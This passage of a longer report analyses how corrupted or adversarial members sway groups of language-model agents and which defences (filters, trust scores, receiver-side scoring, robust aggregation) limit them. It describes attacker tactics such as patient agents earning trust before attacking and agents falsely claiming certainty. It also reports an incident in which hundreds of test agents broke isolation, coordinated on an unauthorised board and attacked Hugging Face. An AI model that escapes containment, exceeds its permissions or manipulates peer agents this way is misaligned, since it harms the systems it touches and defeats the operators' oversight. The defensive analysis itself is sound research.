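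A similar fault struck Prysm alone in December 2025, shortly after an upgrade. About a quarter of the votes went missing, but the remaining three-quarters were enough for the chain to keep finalising blocks. The two episodes differed because a failing client can stop finality if it has more than a third of the votes, but not if it has less. A bug in a client with more than two-thirds could do worse and finalise an invalid block, even if every validator followed its software faithfully.

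### What diversity buys and what it costs

Diversity helps against both kinds of shared failure. If a flaw captures one model family, a group split equally among four families can still prevent a disaster that a single-family group could not. The measured gain against honest mistakes is smaller. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, mixing models raised the effective number of agents in a group of ten from 1.4 to only 2.2, because different models still shared many misconceptions.

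Varying copies of a single model also helped somewhat. Begin and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the model's choice of words more random reduced the correlation further, to 0.21 at the most extreme setting, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Neither method protects against an attack on the model itself, since every copy has the same underlying weaknesses.

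Expense used to be the main obstacle to building several versions of a program. The Shape of Code notes that N independent programs cost about N times as much as one, which mostly confined the method to safety-critical systems, and that language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions. But if one model writes every version, they may all share its blind spots, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers at least had different educations.

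A diverse group may also have to accept weaker members. If one model is right 90% of the time and a designer adds two others that are each right 75% of the time, the majority vote is still right exactly 90% of the time, even if all three err independently. With weaker additions, or with positively correlated errors, the vote would usually be worse than the best model alone. In general, adding two equally accurate, independent members makes the vote better than the best member alone only if each addition's odds of being right exceed the square root of the best member's odds. Here the best model's odds are 9 to 1, so each addition needs odds better than 3 to 1, which means accuracy above 75%.

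That calculation is about accuracy. A designer who fears a hidden flaw in the best model may still want to include the weaker ones, because they can block an action that a compromised model proposes. The group will then make more honest mistakes or block more actions in ordinary use. A weaker model may also be easier to take over, in which case adding its family increases the number of votes an attacker can easily get.

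Another option is to compare the members' reasons instead of counting their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the steps where agents' reasoning diverges and has another model decide which line of reasoning is better supported. With small open models, it was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time.

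An auditing model can recover a correct answer only if at least one member found it, so it doesn't help when every member has the same blind spot. An attacker who corrupts the auditing model can also decide every disputed answer, however diverse the other members are.

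## How can a small minority sway or convert the rest?

An agreement protocol gives each member a fixed number of votes, so a liar can't gain influence by being persuasive or persistent. Many groups have no such limit. Their members talk, adjust their views to what they hear, and stop when they seem to agree. Most groups of people work this way, as did the language-model agents that Begin and colleagues set to debate each other. A few members who refuse to adjust their views can have far more influence in these groups than their number suggests.

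### One member that never changes its mind

Four agents estimate how many days a repair will take. A, B and C start at 10, 12 and 14 days, and D starts at 20. In every round, each agent announces its estimate and then adopts the average of all four. If everyone does this, all four estimates become 14 days in the first round and stay there, and D's starting estimate has counted for a quarter of the result.

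Now suppose that D announces 20 every time, whatever it hears.

| Round | A, B and C (days) | D (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 12, 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 each | 20 |
| 2 | 15.5 each | 20 |
| 3 | 16.6 each | 20 |
| 5 | 18.1 each | 20 |
| 10 | 19.5 each | 20 |

The distance between D and the others shrinks by a quarter in each round, so the others end up at 20 days. D didn't need to equivocate or know anything about the repair. If D had held to 200 days, the others would have ended up there instead.

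Adding honest members only delays the takeover. In a group of n, the distance between the honest members' values and the corrupted member's fixed value is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each round. That distance halves in about two and a half rounds with four members, 69 rounds with 100 and 693 with 1,000, but it approaches zero at any group size. An MSR filter, which discards extreme values before averaging, can prevent the takeover if members have enough links.

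### Members that hold on to their first opinion

People don't usually abandon their first opinion completely, and neither do language models. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of opinion change that allows for this. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language-model agents. Member i has a starting belief s_i and a current belief b_i(t), which it updates by the rule

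b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)[α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

Here γ_i is member i's stubbornness, the weight it always gives to its starting belief. The rest goes to a mixture of its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The number α_i is the current belief's share of that mixture, and w_ij is the share of its attention that i gives to neighbour j.

In the repair example, A, B and C have γ = 0 and weigh all four current estimates equally. The table shows where they settle if they are more stubborn and D still insists on 20.

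| Stubbornness of A, B and C (γ) | Where they settle (days) | Gap between A and C | How far D has pulled their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 0 | All the way |
| 0.2 | 15.6, 16.0, 16.4 | 0.8 | Half the way |
| 0.5 | 12.6, 13.6, 14.6 | 2 | A fifth of the way |
| 1 | 10, 12, 14 | 4 | Not at all |

Stubbornness limits D's influence, but it also keeps A, B and C from agreeing with one another, and would do so even if D were honest.

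Extra honest members now do more than delay the outcome. If everyone weighs all current estimates equally, a single member that never moves pulls the others' average by a fraction

(1 − γ)/(1 + γ(n − 1))

of the distance between them. With γ = 0.2, this is 50% in a group of four, 29% in a group of ten and 4% in a group of 100. With γ = 0, it is 100% at every size. A larger group is therefore safer only if its members keep some weight on what they believed before the discussion.

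### Position and attention

These figures assume that everyone hears everyone else and pays equal attention to each. Abedini and colleagues analysed a star network, where all messages pass through a central hub. In their model, each honest member has a susceptibility, ψ. Once beliefs have settled, the member's belief is a weighted average of its neighbours' average belief, with weight ψ, and its own starting belief, with weight 1 − ψ.

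The table applies their formulas to members with ψ = 0.8 who divide their attention equally among their neighbours. It shows how much of the group's final average comes from the attacker's opinion.

| Where the attacker sits | Group of 6 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub of a star | 83% | 80% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 54% | 5% |
| At the edge of a star | 40% | 3% |

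Growing a group from six members to 100 almost removes the attacker's influence, unless the attacker is the hub of a star network. Each outer member of a star hears only from the hub, so adding members doesn't reduce the hub's influence on it.

An attacker can also keep its influence in a large group by attracting more than its share of attention. In a group where everyone hears everyone, it supplies more than half of the final average when the attention each honest member gives it exceeds

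((n − 2)/n) × (1 − ψ)/ψ.

For ψ = 0.8, the limit rises with group size but never exceeds 25%. An agent that gets a quarter of everyone's attention, perhaps by sounding more certain or writing more, would dominate a group of any size.

Abedini and colleagues then tested whether language models behave like this. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and each round every agent reported how likely it thought each answer was. One agent defended a wrong answer throughout. The researchers used only questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker, and counted how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. On average across six models, this happened 65% of the time when the attacker was at the hub of a star network, 33% when every agent heard every other agent, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge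 of the star.

One attacker in a group of six is 17%, well below the one-third limit. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because these agents weren't running an agreement protocol. If they had voted before the discussion, the honest majority would usually have won, since most honest agents start with the right answer on questions this easy.

The fitted Friedkin–Johnsen rule explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs, depending on the model and the type of question. When Abedini and colleagues fitted the rule to the first rounds and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, it explained between 77% and 97%. However, beliefs usually settle in under ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well.

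Groups of eight generally resisted the attacker better than groups of four, as the theory predicts, and extra members helped least when the attacker was at the hub. But the experiments cover only four to eight agents. Going from four to eight also halves the attacker's share of the group, from 25% to 12.5%, so the results don't show that a larger group can withstand the same share of attackers.

### Trust that an attacker can earn

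A designer can try to reduce the attention that bad members get, instead of making every member stubborn. Abedini and colleagues had a trusted manager score each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers. The manager attached the scores to the agents' later messages and told the agents to give more weight to high scorers. In a second version, the manager kept updating the scores by checking a random fifth of the later questions.

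The table shows how often agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The "patient" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and attacks only afterwards.

| Model | No scores | Fixed scores, ordinary attacker | Fixed scores, patient attacker | Updated scores, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
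| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores work well against an attacker that is always wrong, but they are much worse than no scores against a patient one, because the manager ends up telling everyone to follow the attacker. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continuing to update the scores solves this problem. Their figures support that for two of the five models. For the other three, the patient attacker still did more damage than an attacker facing no defence.

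The method also needs a manager that everyone trusts and a supply of questions with known answers. A group with both could often do without a discussion.

### Minorities and tipping points

In the averaging model, a minority's influence grows smoothly with its size. With γ = 0.2, ten members of a group of 100 who insist on the same value pull the others 29% of the way toward it, and 33 such members pull the others 57% of the way. But many decisions, such as which of two names to use for something, have no halfway point. In these decisions, a minority may have almost no effect until it reaches a certain size, and then win over everyone.

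Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a simple model of how a minority can convert a majority. Each member holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other. If not, the listener adds it to the one it has. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority, which holds A and never changes.

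When committed members make up less than about 10% of a very large group (9.8% by the exact formula), the group settles into a mixture in which most members still hold only B. Above that share, everyone converts to A. The change is sudden, since about 65% of the group still holds only B just below the threshold.

In a finite group the minority always wins eventually, because a long enough run of lucky encounters is bound to occur. The threshold determines how long this takes. Above it, the time grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so doubling the group adds only a fixed amount. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so doubling the group roughly squares it, and a committed 5% of a large group would in practice never convert the rest.

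*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar contest with people. The researchers recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

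In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21%, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the one that switched had only one more confederate than the one that didn't.

Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and Centola and colleagues stress that they don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. But the experiment does show that a committed minority of well under half the group can overturn a convention that everyone else has a financial reason to keep.

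### Why the thresholds differ

Much of the gap between 10% and 25% comes from how far back members look when choosing. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a member who holds B becomes open to A after hearing it once, and converts if they hear A again before hearing B. Centola and colleagues found that their participants behaved more as if they remembered about the last 12 encounters and chose the name that would have matched most often.

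A short calculation shows the effect of memory. Let C be the committed share of a very large group, and let p be the share of all members currently using the new name. A member that looks back over M encounters switches if the new name was the more common one, which happens with some probability g(p). (If there is a tie, it tosses a coin.) The group is in balance when

p = C + (1 − C)g(p).

If C is small, p gets stuck at a low value because hardly anyone meets the new name often enough to switch. The tipping point is the smallest C at which this no longer happens.

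| Encounters remembered (M) | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 39% |

Simulations by Centola and colleagues put the threshold in large groups at 24.3% when members remember their last 12 encounters. This agrees with a calculation of how likely a member is to meet the new name in at least seven of those 12 encounters, assuming no one else has switched. The chance is only about one in 20,000 when the committed share is 10%, but 1.4% when it is 25%. Those few early converts then use the new name themselves, which makes the next conversions more likely.

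The size of the minority needed also depends on differences between members. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, gives a range of 10% to 40% when some individuals are more committed than others. When Centola and colleagues modelled people with a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger.

### Language models have favourites

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with language models. Each group ran on one of four models and usually had 24 agents, each of which could see its last five encounters. The names were single letters, and agents gained points for matching their partner and lost points otherwise. Nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group. The groups still reached a shared name, usually within about 15 rounds.

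The researchers then let a group settle on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. Again, the whole group switched once the committed agents exceeded a critical share, but that share depended heavily on which name the group was using. Each model had a stronger name, which its groups tended to adopt when they started without an agreed name, and overturning it took a larger minority than overturning the weaker one. The size of this difference varied widely between models.

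These preferences came from how the agents reacted to their history. In one case, agents with no history showed no clear bias between M and Q, but after two particular failed encounters they chose M 84.8% of the time. With the two letters swapped in that history, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent that followed the majority of its encounters would choose Q after the swapped history as often as M after the original. The table's 17% for a memory of five applies only to such agents.

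Some biases appear only after agents interact, so a designer can't find them by testing one agent at a time. An attacker may need very few agents to move a group towards something its model already favours, but many to move it the other way.

All three studies of committed minorities concern choices in which neither option is more correct than the other. They are therefore good evidence about conventions, such as which format to use or what counts as acceptable behaviour, but weaker evidence about facts, where members may have independent reasons to resist the minority. The models that Ashery and colleagues tested are also old by now. The latest were Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

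The thresholds also can't be compared directly with the one-third limit. In a group of 100 running the generals' procedure, 25 traitors can't stop the 75 loyal members from agreeing, however long they try. But 25 committed members can convert the other 75 in the naming game, because each convert then helps spread the new name.

### When each convert makes more converts

So far the committed members have stayed the same in number, and their converts could still change back. The danger grows if an attack turns its targets into attackers. A corrupted agent might, for example, send messages that cause other agents to stop following the procedure and pass on the same messages. Each new victim then adds to f. (An agent that repeats a false claim in good faith is still honest and doesn't count towards f.)

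Epidemiologists describe spread by the reproduction number R, the average number of others that each infected individual infects. If R is below one, an outbreak that starts with f₀ members reaches on average

f₀/(1 − R)

members in total before it dies out. Two corrupted agents with R = 0.8 lead to ten altogether, which a group of 100 with a limit of 33 can withstand. With R = 0.95 they lead to 40, which it can't.

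If R is above one, the number of corrupted agents grows until the attack runs out of targets or someone intervenes. With R = 1.3, two corrupted agents among 100 push the total past 33 after six generations of spread, if we ignore the slowdown as targets become scarce. Starting with one corrupted agent instead of two delays this by only three generations, to the ninth. Bringing R below one can stop the spread altogether.

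In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) estimated R for false claims passing between language-model agents. In the main experiments, six agents built on three different models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. In some runs, one or two of the agents inserted false claims. Jamshidi also varied the number of agents.

| Agents | R without a defence | False claims without a defence | R with a defence |
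|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 9.4% | 0.68 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 11.8% | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1.19 | 13.9% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 15.7% | 0.96 |

The defence checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to agents that had made false ones, and cut off the worst. It kept R below one at every size tested, but by a shrinking margin. R under attack also depended on how agents were linked. It was 0.86 when each agent heard only its neighbours in a ring, 1.13 when everyone heard everyone, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs.

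The number of corrupted agents did not predict the damage well. Two agents that coordinated their false claims produced an R of about 0.8, while a single agent that inserted claims in the first round produced about 1.05, though it inserted more claims in total. Corrupting the component that checked claims did more damage than either, with an R of 1.21.

These figures should be read with caution. Jamshidi calculated R by adding up the estimated probabilities that one agent will adopt another's claim and averaging the total per agent, rather than by counting how many agents each false claim converted. Since each additional link adds a probability to the total, R tends to rise with group size even if no agent becomes easier to persuade. With three agents, R was below one, which should mean that false claims die out, yet their rate rose by 18% between the first round and the last. New mistakes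 by the agents could explain this, but then we can't predict from R alone whether errors will grow.

The preprint also reports inconsistent values of R when nobody attacks, 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular value of R, or for a critical group size between three and six.

The main finding of Jamshidi's study also seems to conflict with that of Abedini and colleagues, whose larger groups resisted better, but the two studies measured different things. Abedini and colleagues used only questions that every honest agent answered correctly without an attacker, so each extra agent usually supported the right answer. Jamshidi's agents also made their own mistakes, so each extra agent added another source of errors and another way for errors to spread. Adding agents probably helps a group when they know the answer and harms it when they mostly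 repeat what they hear.

### Restoring members faster than they fall

Given enough time, even a slow attacker can exceed any fixed limit. If someone corrupts two members of a group of 100 every hour and nobody repairs them, the number of corrupted members passes 33 in the seventeenth hour.

Castro and Liskov addressed this in their later work on PBFT by restoring every server from a clean copy at regular intervals, whether or not it seems faulty. The limit f then applies to each window of time, so any number of servers can become faulty over the system's life as long as fewer than a third do so within one window. In the group of 100, restoring each member every 12 hours would keep the number corrupted at any moment to about 24. Restoring each member once a day would allow 48, which is more than a third.

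A group must restore corrupted members sooner if they can convert others. If each corrupted member converts 0.3 members per hour until someone restores it after T hours, it converts 0.3T others on average, so R is below one only if T is less than about three hours and twenty minutes. A 12-hour schedule that is good enough against the steady attacker would give an R of 3.6 here.

Restoring a member also has to remove whatever corrupted it. A server that restarts with the same flaw or the same stolen key is as easy to capture as before. A language-model agent that restarts and then rereads the messages that misled it may be misled again, so the operator also has to remove those messages from the shared record. If every member runs the same model, an attacker may be able to retake them all at once, in which case restoring them more often would not help.

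### Seven hundred agents out of 1,200

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

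Those totals fit more than one account of how participation grew. A few agents may have started the attack and drawn in others, who drew in more. Or hundreds of similar agents with the same task may have found the board and each made the same decision because they shared a model, with little persuasion involved. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know when each agent first read about the attack, when it joined, and what similar agents did without access to the board. Cutting the links between agents prevents the first process but not the second.

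A design that tolerates fewer than a third of 1,200 members being Byzantine allows for at most 399, and about 58% of these agents took part. The bound would not have applied even if only 300 had joined, because it limits how many members can deviate before the rest can no longer agree on a result, and these agents had no common result to agree on. The 500 or so that stayed out could not vote to stop the others. As with the any-one rule, each agent could act alone, so the limit has to come from what each agent can do.

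## How many corrupted members do groups of language-model agents survive in experiments?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no joint decision to make. Other researchers have given groups of language-model agents a shared task, made some members faulty or hostile, and measured how often the rest still succeeded. Results range from groups that a single bad member can paralyse to groups that survive six bad members out of seven. They differ mainly because the bad members did different things and the researchers defined success differently.

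### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested one of the simplest joint decisions in *Can AI Agents Agree?* Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must agree on one of those starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sends all the others the same message, containing a proposal and the reason for it, and then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if the agents vote to stop in time, all the honest agents hold the same number, and at least one honest agent started with that number.

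Even without an adversary, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The choice of model mattered most. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. When the instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1%, compared with 75.4% when they didn't, and the groups took about twice as long to agree. (The paper gives 25 runs for each setting, but 600 runs over its twelve settings would be 50 each.)

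Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, making between a ninth and a third of the group adversarial. Even one adversary made success much rarer. The groups mostly lost liveness rather than validity, since the honest agents often ran out of time without settling on a number but seldom settled on a wrong one.

The stopping rule may explain part of this. With one adversary, six of the nine agents must vote to stop, so the game can end even if the adversary and two honest agents don't vote to stop. With three or four adversaries, stopping takes eight votes, so if the adversaries withhold theirs, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

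The instructions may also have contributed. According to one line, honest agents could win only if all agents proposed the same number, but according to another, only the honest agents had to match. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while an adversary kept proposing a different number.

Anand and Pappas used a similar game without the stopping vote. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end. They used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, in a network where everyone heard everyone. Such a group could in theory withstand seven adversaries, because the total of 22 agents equals 3 × 7 + 1. But with six adversaries, the honest agents did not agree in any of the 30 runs, ten each with 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

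An MSR filter, set to the actual number of adversaries and applied before the agents saw one another's proposals, almost eliminated these failures. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each percentage comes from ten runs.

| Temperature | Adversaries | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
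| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

The filter also worked when it removed more numbers than it needed to. When set for six adversaries, it produced agreement in every run with none, two or four present, so a designer may need to know only an upper limit on their number. Even with no adversaries, it raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, probably because it left each agent with fewer and more similar numbers to consider.

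The filter made little difference on a network where some agents couldn't receive each other's messages. Agents without the filter already agreed in most runs with up to four adversaries, the most the network was robust enough to handle.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. With two adversaries, the unfiltered agents agreed in 10% of runs in the test above at temperature 0.5, 30% in another test, and 20% to 70% in a third that varied the number of rounds. Anand and Pappas also didn't tell the adversaries about the filter, and it was bound to catch their extreme proposals.

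Neither game tests the one-third limit, which arises in the Byzantine generals problem because traitors can tell different peers different things. In these games, the adversaries sent everyone the same message. The honest agents all had the same list of proposals, so they could have agreed at once by following a fixed rule, such as adopting the number agent 1 announced in the first round, however many adversaries there were. Taking the median would also have kept the result within the range of the honest agents' proposals, as long as honest agents were a majority.

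Berdoz and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that an honest agent must have started with the chosen number, and no rule can guarantee this. If nine agents announce nine different numbers and one agent is an adversary, nobody can tell which number to avoid. But the groups nearly always failed because the models kept changing their proposals or did not vote to stop. A short program with a fixed rule would have avoided both problems.

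### Six bad agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a far more hopeful conclusion in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that groups of seven could still give correct answers with six malicious members (86%). Some groups solved school mathematics problems. Others answered questions that sounded dangerous but were mostly harmless, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. A model should answer the harmless ones rather than refuse.

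The six "malicious" agents were weaker models given the same kind of instructions as the honest agent, rather than instructions to mislead. In one set of tests, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the other six on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did much worse.

In one version of the method, each agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. Agents switch to the answer of a more confident neighbour, and the group then chooses the answer whose supporters are most confident on average. When all seven agents could communicate with each other, the group got 90% of the mathematics problems right.

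But 70% of the agents' answers to those problems were right before they exchanged anything. Even if the honest agent made no mistakes, the six malicious ones must have been right at least 65% of the time. On the questions that sounded dangerous, only 26% of the first answers and 30% of the group's final answers were acceptable. The method therefore did well only when most of the "malicious" agents were right.

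The other version uses a small classifier to estimate whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations as it answers, instead of asking the agent how confident it is. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they had already marked as right or wrong. In this test, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the other six on the older Llama 3 8B. Only one in seven first answers was right, but the group chose the right answer to all ten questions in both tasks.

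This is a stronger result, because one right answer prevailed over six wrong ones. But it depended on the classifier, which had learned to recognize right answers. The classifier also needs access to the internals of every model, including the malicious ones, and an attacker running their own agent could supply false readings.

### One agent that claims to be certain

Lee and colleagues tested how well self-reported confidence works when an agent lies about it. Their main tests used seven agents: four strong honest ones, two weaker honest ones, and one adversary that repeated a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before discussion to 14.3% after.

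Those averages include the adversary. For the six honest agents alone, accuracy fell from about 80% to 17%, even though the strong ones ran on GPT-5 and the weaker ones on GPT-4o. Under the method, any agent that was less than completely certain adopted the adversary's answer, so the honest agents had little defence. The adversary made up one-seventh of the group, well below both one-third and one-half.

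Lee and colleagues propose receiver-side scoring, in which agents judge each other's answers and ignore what the others claim about themselves. In each round, every agent takes four steps:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score each answer it receives, as well as its own, from 0 to 1.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number, but only if they score below its own.
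4. It revises its answer after reading the rest.

This resembles an MSR filter, except that it ranks answers by how good they seem and discards only the lowest-ranked ones. With the same kind of adversary and the same questions, average accuracy began and ended at 69.5%.

The table compares the two methods when every agent hears every other agent. The percentages are averages over all seven agents, before and after six rounds of discussion.

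| Task | Strong model | Adversaries | Self-reported confidence | Receiver-side scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 69.0% to 14.3% | 69.5% to 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 52.7% to 42.3% | 53.7% to 54.1% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.9% to 0% | 61.4% to 58.6% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% to 5.7% | 57.1% to 53.3% |

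Receiver-side scoring mostly preserved the accuracy that honest agents had before the discussion. In the last row, the four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem before the discussion and the three adversaries solved none, so a simple majority vote then would have been right every time. After six rounds with receiver-side scoring, the honest agents' accuracy had fallen to 93%. Weaker honest agents sometimes gained from the discussion. On the 100 mathematics problems, their accuracy rose from 26% to 34%, while the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78%.

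The method also requires many more model calls. Seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds on one question, compared with seven if each simply answers. The method depends on the agents' judgement too, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. Their adversary did not try to write answers that would score well, whereas a real attacker would.

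### When members can check an answer

A group doesn't need an honest majority if every member can check the result. Suppose 100 agents have to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. One honest agent finds 83 and 97 and sends them to the only other honest agent. The other 98 send it false answers. The second honest agent can multiply each pair and keep the one that works, no matter how many false answers it receives.

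This is consistent with the one-third theorem, which applies when members must agree on things they can't check, such as what the commander told someone else. A lieutenant can check a signed order, so signatures reduce the number of generals needed when messages arrive on time.

Checking ensures that an answer is right, but not that everyone adopts the same one. If a problem has several right answers, a Byzantine agent can send one to half of the group and another to the rest. Honest agents that had to act together would still need an agreement procedure. Some claims are much harder to check than others. For example, the group can't refute a liar who says that a problem has no solution until someone finds one.

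Few of the tasks people give language models can be checked exactly, as multiplication can. The classifier used by Zheng and colleagues and the scores used by Lee and colleagues only estimate whether an answer is right. With an imperfect checker, the number of liars matters again. In separate tests on mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues' classifiers were wrong about 15% of the time. If a checker wrongly accepts 15% of false answers, independently of each other, the chance that at least one passes is 15% with one liar, 62% with six and 96% with twenty.

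An attacker with a copy of the checker can do even better by trying different answers until one passes. Begin and colleagues found that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so if all the honest agents check answers with the same model, that one answer may fool them all.

### Where the faulty agent sits

In many systems, the agents have different jobs and never vote. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six such systems. The systems had two to five agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes into its messages. The systems wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and compared pieces of text, and the researchers scored each task from 0 to 100.

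| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Several agents work together and report to one above them | 5.5 points |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to redundancy. The top agent receives several versions of the same answer, so it is more likely to detect that one is wrong. In a linear system, the next agent receives only the faulty version.

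However, the faulty agent was never the one that produced the final result. For example, in a system where two agents debated before a judge, Huang and colleagues corrupted a debater but not the judge. Their results don't show that a hierarchy can survive a corrupted judge, and the star networks in earlier sections suggest it would do badly.

The comparison also covers only two systems for each structure. One linear system and one flat system only wrote code, the task on which performance fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This may account for some of the difference between the structures, depending on how Huang and colleagues weighted the averages.

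Two measures recovered much of the lost performance. One told agents to challenge the messages they received, and the other added an inspector that corrected messages in transit. Together they recovered 96.4% of the loss in the best case. An inspector that reads and rewrites every message would also be a valuable target for attackers.

According to Berdoz and colleagues, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic found in 2025 that one deceptive member could cancel the benefit of a "mixture of agents", in which models build on each other's drafts.

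### Safer ways to combine answers

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) divides the group into workers, who write answers, and evaluators, who mark them. Each evaluator gives every answer five marks, for qualities such as logical consistency. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' marks, which is the set of five marks with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' sets. It then chooses the answer that scores highest. The design assumes that a majority of the workers and a majority of the evaluators are honest.

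Jo and Park tested the system on one question with eight honest evaluators and a varying number of Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven it chose the bad one, so an honest majority of eight out of 15 was not enough in this case.

A simpler rule, taking the ordinary median of each answer's total marks, would have worked despite the seven liars. Jo and Park list the totals, out of 100, that each honest evaluator gave. All eight gave the best answer at least 66 and the bad answer at most 39. With the seven liars included, the medians would be 66 and 39. The geometric median probably failed because the liars gave identical marks and pulled it in the same direction, while the honest evaluators disagreed about individual marks and partly cancelled each other out. A single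 question can't show how often this would happen.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, select an answer by similarity, without evaluators. Their rule turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores the similarity of every pair, with 1 meaning identical. In a group of m agents with up to f malicious ones, the rule adds up each answer's similarity to the m − f − 2 answers most like it and chooses the answer with the highest total. Krum, described earlier, selects gradients in almost the same way.

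Wang and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one is greater than

1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)),

with a probability greater than

1 − m exp(−ε²/2σ²).

Here σ measures how far honest answers tend to stray from the correct one, and ε can be any positive number. A larger ε makes the guarantee more likely to hold but allows a worse answer. The formula requires m > 2f + 1, so honest agents must outnumber malicious ones by at least two.

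The table shows how the guarantee changes with the size of the group. A smaller C² means the chosen answer must be closer to the correct one. The last column compares the maximum chance that the guarantee fails with that for ten agents, at the same ε and σ.

| Agents (m) | Malicious agents (f) | C² | Maximum chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10.2 | Same |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | Same |
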